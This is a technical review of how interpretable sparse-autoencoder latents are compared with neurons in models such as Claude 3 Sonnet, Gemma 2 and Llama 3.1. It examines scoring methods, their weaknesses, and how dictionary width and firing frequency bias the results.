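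This sample contained far more activity than ordinary text does, so Bricken and colleagues computed a second version of the score that weighted each example by how common such activity really is. Many latents' scores then fell to nearly zero, while neurons' scores fell less, because false alarms lower the score much more when a unit is rarely active. The researchers reasonably treat this as a defect of the weighted score, but it also means that the latents' higher scores depended on a sample rich in activating text.

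The neurons were also much less sparse. In the random examples, latents were at zero on 88% of tokens on average, compared with 54% for neurons, so neurons were active almost four times as often. An explanation has more to account for when a unit is active more often. The study can't separate this effect from that of the directions the dictionary learned.

The researchers did have one reason to doubt that sparsity alone would rescue neurons. Before settling on dictionaries, they had trained models whose neurons were forced to be sparse, in some cases with only one active at a time. Superposition is impossible in such a model, yet its neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small example. Suppose a text contains one of four equally common patterns, A, B, C or D, each followed by its own next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires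 only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, and the loss is

$$\ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Because the neuron with two meanings gives a lower loss, training pushes the model toward it. This argument applies to neurons that are sparse during training, so it doesn't show what would happen if researchers took an ordinary model and counted only each neuron's strongest activations.

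The third test examined which tokens a unit promotes rather than when it fires. Claude received the explanation it had already written and a list of 100 tokens, half chosen at random and half from those the unit promotes most strongly. For each token, it judged whether the token would plausibly come next after the unit fired. Claude's accuracy averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

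This may be the best evidence in the paper. The dictionary trains only on activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them, so nothing in its training pushes a latent to promote tokens that fit its explanation. For latents and neurons alike, the explainer saw ten of the unit's most promoted tokens, but the researchers excluded those from the test. The method is easiest to apply in a model with one layer, where a unit's effect on the next token is close to a simple sum. In a deeper model, later layers can change the effect.

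Latents were also more reproducible than neurons. The researchers trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting point, and looked for the closest match to each unit. The median correlation with that match was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons. Some of this difference may arise because each latent had thousands of possible matches, while each neuron had 512.

### A control with shuffled weights

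A dictionary might find interpretable latents because of structure in the text, even if the model has learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained transformer, which kept the overall distribution of weights but destroyed the structure that training had produced. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model and ran the same tests on its latents.

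On the automated activation test, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's.

The reason was that many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", even at their weakest activations. Such latents are trivial to explain and predict. Even a model with meaningless weights passes information about the current token into its hidden layer, where a dictionary can recover it. The shuffled model's remaining latents were polysemantic and scored about as badly as neurons. When the researchers excluded single-token latents from both models, the trained model's latents scored higher.

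The trained model's latents also did better on the other tests. Their median score on the next-token test was 74%, against 53% for neurons and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled model. Human raters also scored them higher, though partly because the rubric gave points for sensible effects on the next token, which a shuffled model can't have.

A high average activation score doesn't show that the dictionary has found anything the model learned, because the control shows that a dictionary trained on a broken model can score higher. A set of latents can also beat a set of neurons just by containing more units that track single words. Later studies have repeated this kind of control on other models. In this paper, the evidence that latents reflect something learned comes mainly from the next-token test and the more complex latents, and it is decent evidence for a model this small.

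### Claude 3 Sonnet

Findings from a one-layer model might not hold in a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They compared neurons with latents from the smallest dictionary.

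The researchers first checked whether the latents merely reproduced the activity of individual neurons, which would make training a dictionary a waste of effort. This was possible because the residual stream includes the output of all earlier MLP blocks. They correlated the activations of a random subset of latents with those of every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also inspected the best matches for a random set of latents and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the latents and their matching neurons.

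A correlation of 0.3 accounts for at most 9% of the variation in a latent's activity, so most latents clearly aren't copies of neurons. But low correlations don't show that no neuron responds to the same concept. Suppose a latent is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and a neuron is active on all of those tokens and others too, a share $q$ in total. If both are simply on or off, their correlation is

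$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and $q$ at 10%, this is about 0.09, even though the neuron fires whenever the concept is present. A polysemantic neuron would give a low value like this, and so would a monosemantic neuron for a broader concept.

Templeton and colleagues recognised that neurons could be interpretable without matching any latent, so they rated latents and neurons separately. They first inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand. They found the neurons significantly less interpretable, typically because they were active in several unrelated contexts. The 2023 ratings were blind, but Templeton and colleagues don't say whether this inspection was.

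They then scored 100 random latents and 100 random neurons with the earlier automated method, now using Claude 3 Opus to write the explanations and predict the activations. The latents scored significantly higher on average. Claude 3 Opus also rated how well the text that activated each unit matched its explanation, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Latents again scored higher than neurons, which this time came from the layer just before. For a few hand-picked latents, the researchers also compared ratings at different activation strengths and found that the text matched the explanation less closely when activations were weaker.

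One hundred latents and 100 neurons are enough to establish a large difference in averages. But 100 latents are a very small sample of a dictionary with a million, and they provide little evidence about the rarer kinds. Inactive latents were a further problem in the larger dictionaries. In the 34-million version, 65% never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, against about 2% in the version that the researchers compared with neurons.

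The difference in sparsity was probably large as well. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which is less than 0.03% of the dictionary. The researchers used the neurons without raising their thresholds or keeping only the strongest few. The latents also came from the residual stream, while the neurons came from MLP blocks. The result is good evidence that a random latent from this dictionary is easier to explain than a random neuron, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the directions that the dictionary learned.

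### How later accounts described the results

The 2023 papers made more limited claims than many summaries of them. Bricken and colleagues claimed that latents were significantly more monosemantic than neurons, but didn't believe they were completely monosemantic, since weak activations might hide some unrelated meanings. They also said that not all of their latents were cleanly interpretable. Anthropic's announcement likewise described evidence for "better units of analysis than individual neurons". In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues wrote that the two papers had demonstrated that autoencoders could extract "interpretable, monosemantic features" from transformers. That description is fair for latents such as the Arabic one, but the data don't support it for the typical latent.

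A model's neurons carry everything that passes through their layer, but a dictionary reproduces only part of it, and the scores don't measure the rest. The results therefore don't show that dictionaries make the model itself interpretable, though readers have also taken them that way. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in one layer of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Bricken and colleagues found that their main dictionary preserved 79% of the MLP block's contribution to prediction, but warned against reading too much into that number, because capturing the remainder may take a very large number of rare latents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

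A latent's name can also be misleading. The best-known latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic used it to make a version of the model that kept mentioning the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the name fits only the latent's strongest activations, and that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge.

Some accounts get the experiments wrong. In a company blog post, *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity*, Bronsdon describes a study of the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small in which human raters found that 70% of nearly 15,000 latents mapped cleanly to single concepts. Bricken and colleagues actually studied a one-layer transformer of their own, and the human ratings came from one person, who scored 162 units.

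## Latents and neurons of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same tests

Early comparisons did not correct for neurons being far less sparse than latents. Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison in two open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and counted a neuron as active on a token only when it was among the strongest in its layer. The latents still scored much higher. For the median latent in Gemma, the scorer answered 76% of the fuzzing questions correctly, against 62% for the median neuron. In Llama the figures were 81% and 55%. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite these results as a large part of why researchers prefer dictionaries to neurons.

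### Millions of explanations, hundreds of scores

The "millions of features" in the paper's title are latents that the team explained, but it scored far fewer. Most comparisons of methods use a set of just over 500 latents, and some use only 100.

Cost is the likely reason. The team estimates that Llama 3.1 70B can explain a million latents for $200, while scoring them with both detection and fuzzing would cost about $12,600 at 100 passages per latent. The main tests used 200 passages per latent. The $200 estimate looks too low, because 40 passages of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens per latent, which would cost about $440 per million latents at the price implied by the scoring estimates. Even so, scoring costs far more than explaining. When EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, described a first version of the pipeline in July 2024, it put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2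 latents at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

Each latent in the test set had 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. Ten of the activating passages came from each activation decile, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. This is a harder test than OpenAI's, in which all the activating excerpts were among the strongest. Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and scored the explanations.

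A few hundred units are enough for a reliable median. With scores this spread out, the median of 500 units would typically vary by about 0.01 between random samples.

A more serious problem is that the sample excludes the rarest latents. In Gemma's dictionaries of 131,000 latents, an average of 30% fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and half of those never fired. Scoring alone requires 100 passages that activate a latent, so many of these latents must be missing from the results. Some were rare only in this text. On the Pile, which is closer to the dictionaries' training data, 15% fired fewer than 200 times and only 1% never fired.

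Even if the full 30% of latents that are missing had scored at the bottom of the range, the median for the whole dictionary would fall from 0.76 to about 0.68, still above the neurons' 0.62.

### The main results

The table gives the median score for each kind of unit, with the range of the middle half of scores in brackets. "Top 32" means only the 32 strongest neurons in a layer count as active on each token. The random dictionary has 131,072 randomly chosen directions, of which the 50 strongest count as active. The "above chance" columns show the median minus 0.5.

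| Units | Fuzzing | Above chance | Detection | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.26 | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.24 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.23 | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) | 0.20 |
| Gemma, top 32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.12 | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) | 0.09 |
| Gemma, top 256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.09 | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) | 0.07 |
| Llama, residual stream latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.31 | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) | 0.33 |
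| Llama, MLP latents | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.29 | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) | 0.29 |
| Llama, top 32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.05 | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) | 0.03 |
| Llama, top 256 neurons | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.04 | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) | 0.03 |
| Random dictionary | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.05 | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) | 0.04 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.01 | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | 0.01 |

The raw scores understate the difference because guessing earns 0.5. On fuzzing, the margin above 0.5 was about twice as large for Gemma's latents as for its top-32 neurons, and about six times as large for Llama's. The median Llama neuron did no better than the median unit of the random dictionary, but this comparison is rough because the team modelled that dictionary's sparsity on Gemma's dictionaries.

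In Gemma, the scores of latents and neurons overlap considerably. A quarter of the neurons scored 0.70 or more on fuzzing, while a quarter of the latents scored 0.67 or less. If scores in each group followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true, a random latent would score higher than a random neuron about 78% of the time. Knowing that a unit is a latent is therefore a fairly weak guide to whether its explanation is good. In Llama the scores overlap much less, and the same calculation gives 97%.

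It isn't clear why Llama's neurons did so much worse than Gemma's. Both models have 14,336 neurons per layer, and the team kept the same number active in each.

The results for Llama's neurons also look hard to reconcile with the average simulation score of 0.38 that Choi and colleagues got for neurons in the instruction-tuned version of this model, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. With the same scorer, Paulo and colleagues got a median simulation score of only 0.29 for Gemma's latents. These two scores don't show that neurons are easier to explain than latents, because Choi and colleagues kept the best of many descriptions and tested them mostly on strong activations, while Paulo and colleagues tested activations of every strength. The neuron results do suggest that a neuron can look close to uninterpretable on one test and moderately interpretable on another. Nobody has run both tests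 on Llama's latents and neurons.

### How much of the difference is sparsity

Even when only 32 neurons are kept per token, the average neuron is active almost six times as often as the average latent. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, the average neuron is active on 0.22% of tokens. In a dictionary with 131,000 latents and about 50 active at once, the average latent is active on 0.04%.

The dictionary with 16,000 latents is a better match. Gemma's dictionaries of this width typically have 30 to 75 latents active per token, so the average latent fires on roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of tokens. That is at least about as often as a top-32 neuron, yet the latents had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the neurons. This is probably the paper's best evidence that a dictionary's directions are easier to explain than neurons, and that sparsity isn't the whole reason. It isn't conclusive,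 because averages can hide large differences between units. A few strong neurons may fill many of the 32 places while the others are rarely active.

Cutting the number of active neurons from 256 to 32 meant that neurons were active one-eighth as often, but it raised the median fuzzing score by only 0.03 in Gemma and 0.01 in Llama. If a further cut had a similar effect, Gemma's neurons would score about 0.65 when they were active as rarely as the latents of the wider dictionary. Two settings are not enough to establish a trend, but neuron scores would have to rise much faster than this to match the latents.

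Huang and colleagues pointed out that random passages seldom expose an explanation that is too broad. This helps rare, specific units most, for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest taking non-activating passages from similar latents instead. The 2024 EleutherAI report includes a test that doesn't depend on random passages. It had a language model read each explanation and write ten new examples that should activate the latent. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations of GPT-2 latents, the examples didn't activate the latent.

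The earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet compared neurons with latents from the residual stream, so the difference in location could have explained some of the difference in scores. The Llama results help to test this because Llama's MLP dictionaries take as input the output of the same blocks that contain the neurons. Their latents scored 0.79 on fuzzing, compared with 0.81 for residual stream latents and 0.55 for neurons, so the dictionary's location explains little of the gap between latents and neurons.

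The effect of location is harder to judge for Gemma. Paulo and colleagues report that residual stream dictionaries score higher in both models, but their results table has only two rows for Gemma's latents, and neither is labeled MLP. If the narrower dictionary is an MLP one, the 0.03 difference between the rows combines the effects of width and location.

The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the Llama dictionaries, with 262,000 latents in the results table and data statement but 65,000 in an appendix. This doesn't affect the scores, but with the same number of latents active per token, the average latent would fire four times as often in the smaller version. The Llama rows are therefore unreliable evidence about dictionary width.

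### Which tests agree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations with five tests, including two new ones. Surprisal scoring measures how much more an explanation helps a language model predict activating passages than non-activating ones. Embedding scoring turns the explanation and the passages into vectors and measures whether the explanation is closer to the activating passages than to the non-activating ones.

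Fuzzing and simulation scores agreed closely because both depend on which tokens are active. Embedding and surprisal scores, which depend on the whole passage, correlated at 0.79 with each other but at only 0.15 to 0.41 with fuzzing and simulation. Detection fell between these two groups, correlating at 0.73 with fuzzing and 0.71 with embedding.

The two groups can differ widely on the same latent. One latent's explanation describes verbs and other words that connect clauses or show movement or progression, and it scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. In a passage about closing something down in three months, the latent was active on "to close down", but the simulator predicted activity on "waited" and on a different "to". The explanation gave the right general subject but did not help the simulator find the active words.

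A stronger simulator reduced the disagreement only slightly. On 100 latents, replacing Llama 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation of simulation scores with fuzzing scores from 0.69 to 0.75, and with detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38.

Fuzzing scores also matched people's ratings best, but with only 81 explanations, their small lead over simulation could easily be chance. The rating task favours fuzzing because the two tasks are similar. People saw a passage and chose one of four options, ranging from an explanation unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. This does little to penalise an explanation that is too broad. Surprisal and embedding scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.34 and 0.32, so they are poor substitutes, even though embedding takes little compute.

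### Explanations by people and by models

Human explanations scored about the same as those from Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two main tests. Across 100 latents, the human explanations had median scores of 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Llama 70B's had 0.76 and 0.74, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had 0.75 on both. Explanations from the smaller Llama 8B scored lower, at 0.70 on both.

On simulation, however, human explanations scored higher, with a median of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 70B. OpenAI had also found that people's explanations of neurons scored higher than GPT-4's on simulation. A possible reason is that people are better at specifying which tokens activate a unit and how strongly, and that yes-or-no tests don't reward this detail. If so, fuzzing and detection scores can stop rising while explanations are still improving.

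The choice of explainer nevertheless mattered less than the choice between latents and neurons. Using Llama 70B instead of Llama 8B as the explainer raised the median fuzzing score by 0.06, and giving Llama 70B 40 examples instead of 10 raised it by 0.03. The difference between latents and top-32 neurons was 0.14 in Gemma and 0.26 in Llama. However, these experiments varied the explainer only for latents. Neurons might gain more from a better explainer, especially if each neuron's explanation has to cover several meanings.

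One way around the problem is to leave out explanations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people five passages, four that activated a latent and one intruder that didn't, and asked them to find the intruder. They tested 56 latents from dictionaries trained on the MLP outputs of a small model, SmolLM2 135M. People found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

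Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores for the 56 latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. People usually did better than Claude, so it apparently wasn't relying on patterns that no human could see. The human participants were the researchers themselves, and the study didn't test neurons for comparison. Still, it shows that many latents have a recognisable pattern, whether or not a model can describe it.

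### Latents with a clear effect but no clear cause

Some latents score badly because fuzzing and detection only test what activates them. One latent in layer 32 of Gemma has a detection score of 0.6, and its activating passages have no simple pattern, but activating it makes the model produce words associated with reputation. EleutherAI's 2024 report has a similar example from a Pythia model. From the latent's activating text alone, the explainer described only assorted function words and punctuation marks. When it also received the tokens that the latent promotes, such as "her", "she" and "herself", it linked the latent to female pronouns.

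To measure such effects, Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring. They took passages that activate a latent and cut each one off at the first active token. Gemma then continued the passage twice, once normally and once with the latent's activation increased, writing up to eight tokens each time. A second model judged how well the explanation fitted each continuation. The score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(z \mid i_x) - \log p(z \mid g_x)\big]$$

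where $z$ is the explanation, $g_x$ is the normal continuation of passage $x$, $i_x$ is the altered one, and $p$ is the probability that the second model gives the explanation after reading the continuation. A positive score means that the intervention made the explanation more likely.

A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat a single word, and that effect would be very easy to explain. The team therefore compared only interventions of equal strength, adjusting each one until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount, measured by KL divergence.

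In layer 32, latents from the trained dictionary scored higher than those from a random one, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, but the relationship was weak and largely disappeared in the early layers and the last one. A low fuzzing score therefore doesn't show that a latent has a clear effect on the output, and it is a poor reason to call the latent meaningless.

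Some neurons that scored near chance on fuzzing may also have effects that are easy to describe. The intervention tests didn't check this, because their baselines were random dictionaries and shuffled explanations rather than neurons. Researchers did test it in Anthropic's one-layer model, where explanations were better at predicting the tokens that latents promote than the tokens that neurons promote.

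Later work has improved explanations of effects by refining them over several rounds. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that explains what activates a latent, what it does to the output, and how the two are related. On 100 latents, its explanations of effects scored 66.7%, against 27.8% for an earlier method, Token Change. Its explanations of what activates a latent scored 91.4%. The 66.7% and 91.4% come from different tests, so they don't show that effects are harder to explain than activations.

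### Later checks

The low scores for neurons have some independent support from a later study. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to describe 100 random neurons of an ordinary dense model and then classify 20 passages for each neuron, half of which activated it. Average accuracy was 0.565, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.61. The median detection scores for neurons in Gemma and Llama, between 0.53 and 0.59, all lie within that interval.

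A scorer can do well on the fuzzing test by counting marked tokens, without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that runs a version of EleutherAI's software. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in each non-activating passage but only 1.9 in each activating one. A rule that only counted the marks, given how many the non-activating passages had, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanation.

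This would undermine the results for Gemma and Llama if the scorer had used the same shortcut, but it probably didn't. When Chen rebuilt the passages so that the marks didn't reveal the answer, the score from Llama 3.1 70B, the model Paulo and colleagues used, changed by only 0.001. Chen's test covered only latents, though, not neurons.

Chen also found that absolute scores are hard to reproduce. The same Llama model scored 0.861 when Chen ran it locally, but 0.812 in the stored results for the same latents. This gap of about 0.05 is larger than the difference between Gemma's two dictionaries, and Chen's rerun did not reproduce their order. The gap is much smaller than the difference between latents and neurons in either model.

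The medians in the main table are more trustworthy than the score of any single latent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reworded explanations of latents in two other models without changing their meaning, then scored them again. Lasting differences between latents accounted for more than 80% of the variation in detection scores but only about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores, so detection is a useful check on fuzzing. However, when the researchers drew new activating examples, detection's share fell below 20%. Averages moved much less. In the smaller model, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

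*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the advantage over neurons is small. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons match transcoder latents on the sort eval when the test uses only each unit's strongest activations, but score lower when it covers the full range of activations, as the tests on Gemma and Llama did.

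## Dictionary width, sparsity and how often a latent fires

Latents from dictionaries that are wider or have a lower L0 usually get better explanation scores. One plausible reason is that a wide dictionary can have a separate latent for each concept, while some latents in a narrow one have to cover several. But widening a dictionary or lowering its L0 also makes its latents fire less often, and it is easier for rare latents to score well on the usual tests. Part of the gain may therefore come from the tests. Some other measures get worse as dictionaries get wider.

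### Scores across more than 200 dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues made the broadest comparison of widths and L0 values. They trained dictionaries of seven designs on the residual stream at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of the much smaller Pythia-160M. They trained each design at three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and at six target L0 values. Every dictionary saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data can't explain differences in their scores. They also tested public dictionaries from *Gemma Scope* (2024), which have up to 1 million latents.

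The researchers sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary, excluding any that never fired. GPT-4o mini explained each latent using the passages that activated it most strongly and others sampled in proportion to their activation. It then scored the explanation by judging 14 passages, four of which activated the latent. Two of those four came from the latent's strongest activations and the other two were again sampled in proportion to activation, so the test provides little evidence about weak activations.

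Average scores generally rose with width in all seven designs. In the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, they kept rising up to 1 million latents. A lower L0 often raised scores too. Karvonen and colleagues plot these scores without tabulating them. For a sense of scale, the wider of the two Gemma dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues compared scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher, though the two may also differ in location.

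The wider dictionaries in SAEBench had no extra training data, so each latent had fewer active tokens to learn from. This probably limited their performance, but they still scored higher than the narrower ones. The researchers suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, rather than the lowest possible L0, because several of their other measures improve as L0 rises.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found earlier evidence for the same trends in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4, but tested explanations on smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Their explanations were word patterns instead of sentences. For each latent, an algorithm took up to 16 activating passages, found the shortest run of tokens in each that still activated the latent, and checked which of those tokens a wildcard could replace. In general, dictionaries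 with more latents and a lower L0 were the easiest to describe this way.

Word patterns are easy to test, so the researchers could measure their precision. Random passages that don't match a pattern can't raise its precision, so the result is fairly good evidence that latents are simpler to describe in wider and sparser dictionaries, at least in GPT-2 small and for latents that follow word patterns.

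The one exception to the trend was a dictionary with only 2,048 latents, 512 of them active at once, which was also easy to describe. Its average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, so a pattern that matches almost anything will often correctly predict when such a latent fires.

### Why rare latents get an easier test

The firing frequencies of all the latents in a dictionary add up to its L0. For a dictionary with $N$ latents, the average firing frequency is

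$$\bar{f} = \frac{L_0}{N}$$

At an L0 of 80, widening a dictionary from 4,096 to 65,536 latents reduces how often the average latent fires from about 2% of tokens to 0.12%. Lowering L0 at a fixed width also makes latents fire less often. The trends SAEBench found with width and with L0 could therefore both be effects of firing frequency.

Comparing dictionaries whose latents fire equally often could separate the effect of width from the effect of firing frequency. A dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 20 has about the same average firing frequency as one with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80. If the wider one still scored higher, width would be helping in some way other than by making latents rarer. The paper's main comparison of widths instead averages over dictionaries with L0 values between 40 and 200.

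Firing rarely can raise a latent's score because the non-activating passages in these tests are usually random. Suppose a latent fires only on "Boston", and the explainer describes it as "city names". If 2% of passages name a city and one in 20 of those names Boston, the latent fires on 0.1% of passages.

A scorer that applies the explanation perfectly will accept all 100 activating passages. About two of 100 random non-activating passages will name another city, and the scorer will wrongly accept those, so it gets about 198 of 200 answers right, a detection score of 0.99. If the 100 non-activating passages all name other cities, the scorer accepts them all and scores 0.50, the same as guessing. On SAEBench's mix of 14 passages, the same change would lower the score from 0.99 to 0.29.

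More generally, let $p$ be the share of passages that activate a latent and $q$ the share that fit its explanation, and suppose the explanation covers every activating passage. The explanation's precision on ordinary text is $p/q$. With equal numbers of activating and random non-activating passages, a perfect scorer's detection score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{q-p}{2(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to three latents whose explanations each fit 20 times as many passages as they should.

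| Passages that activate the latent | Passages that fit the explanation | Precision | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | 5% | 0.60 |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 0.99 |

The score rises steeply as the latent gets rarer, even though the explanations are equally imprecise. If the explanations fitted only twice as many passages as they should, the score would rise only from 0.98 to almost 1. The size of the effect in real dictionaries therefore depends on how overly broad their explanations tend to be.

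Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every "stop" was too broad but still got a high simulation score. They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

Wide dictionaries are especially likely to contain latents like the one for Boston. A single latent for a broad concept in a narrow dictionary often becomes several specialised latents in a wider one, which is called feature splitting. *Gemma Scope* treats this as a sign that wide dictionaries don't always use their extra latents to cover more concepts. Passages that activate the other latents from the same split, such as passages about Chicago or Denver, are the most likely to expose a vague explanation, but a random sample will contain very few of them.

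### Tests with similar passages

Paulo and colleagues suggest taking non-activating passages from similar latents. In support, they cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations failed to distinguish a latent from others very similar to it. This suggests that many explanations are too broad, but it does not show how much lower their scores would be on a harder test.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a dictionary for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They used an intruder test like Paulo and Belrose's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for the intruder among five stretches of protein, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each stretch was 33 amino acids long, with some amino acids marked.

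Across 5,640 trials, Claude was right 34% of the time. In most trials, the marked amino acids in the intruder were of a different type from those in the other four stretches, so Claude could often find the intruder without recognising any larger pattern. But in 150 trials, the most common marked amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the rest. On these, Claude did no better than guessing, with an accuracy of 15%, compared with 35% on the other trials for the same latents.

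The researchers also wrote a simple rule that picked the intruder based only on which amino acids were marked. Its accuracy over all the trials was 36%, slightly higher than Claude's. They counted a latent as interpretable if Claude found the intruder in at least half of its trials, and 17 latents met this standard. Sixteen of those 17 also met it when the rule was used instead of Claude.

Some of these latents closely resemble the Boston example. One fires on the amino acid histidine, but mainly where histidine begins a particular three-amino-acid sequence important in certain enzymes. A judge could pass this latent just by noticing the histidine, much as a scorer could pass the Boston latent by noticing cities.

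The drop to chance may be larger here than it would be for text, because the prompt instructed Claude to start from the type of amino acid, and Claude has probably learned more about the contexts of words than about those of amino acids. The study also tested only one width. Its results show that easy comparisons can account for most of a judge's success, but they don't show how much such comparisons contribute to the higher scores of wide language-model dictionaries. SAEBench doesn't show this either, because it used random passages at every width.

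### Latents that miss some of their own concept

Testing on random passages also fails to reveal a fault in the latent itself. A latent for watermelons might fire on half of all mentions of watermelons and miss the rest for no clear reason. The explanation "watermelons" would still get a high detection score, because a random sample of non-activating text would rarely include a missed mention.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using explanations. They gave 15 passages that activated a latent to GPT-4.1 mini and had it write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

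They applied the test to 29 dictionaries from *Gemma Scope*, all for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for firing frequency, so rarity alone doesn't explain it. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven dictionary designs from SAEBench. At a fixed width, dictionaries with a lower L0 had slightly lower sensitivity, even though lowering L0 tends to improve explanation scores.

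To check whether GPT-4.1 mini had written suitable passages, the researchers had people compare new passages with a latent's real examples, without telling them where each passage came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The generated passages therefore seem to have been a fair test.

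Some latents with high explanation scores still have low sensitivity, but they are a minority. In one dictionary with 1 million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested had SAEBench-style scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) fired on no more than a fifth.

This may be partly because specialised latents fire in place of a broader latent on some tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95% of such words but misses an arbitrary 5%, because other latents cover those. Training rewards this because one active latent on a token is sparser than two.

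In *Gemma Scope*'s dictionaries, average sensitivity remained high even at 1 million latents. Rare latents can have much lower sensitivity in dictionaries with less training. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports a test on GPT-2 with dictionaries trained on 10 million tokens, a fiftieth of the amount used in SAEBench. As width rose from 3,072 to 12,288, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common latents fell from 0.998 to 0.956. The number of active latents per token also rose, so the drops can't be attributed to width alone.

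### Latents too rare to score

All these results leave out the rarest latents, which excludes more latents from wide dictionaries than from narrow ones. In the text that Paulo and colleagues used, 30% of the latents in Gemma's 131,000-latent dictionaries fired no more than 200 times, compared with about 10% in the 16,000-latent version.

This difference could matter more than the difference in median scores. If all of these rare latents had scored at the bottom of the range, the median fuzzing score would fall to about 0.68 for the wider dictionary but only to 0.71 for the narrower one, reversing their order. This is a worst case, and many of the rare latents may be interpretable.

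More of the wider dictionary's latents also never fired when the passages were shorter, 15% at 256 tokens compared with 5% at 1,024 tokens, the length used to train it. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionary learned more latents specific to its training data. They also found that the latents that did fire were about equally interpretable on their usual text and on the Pile.

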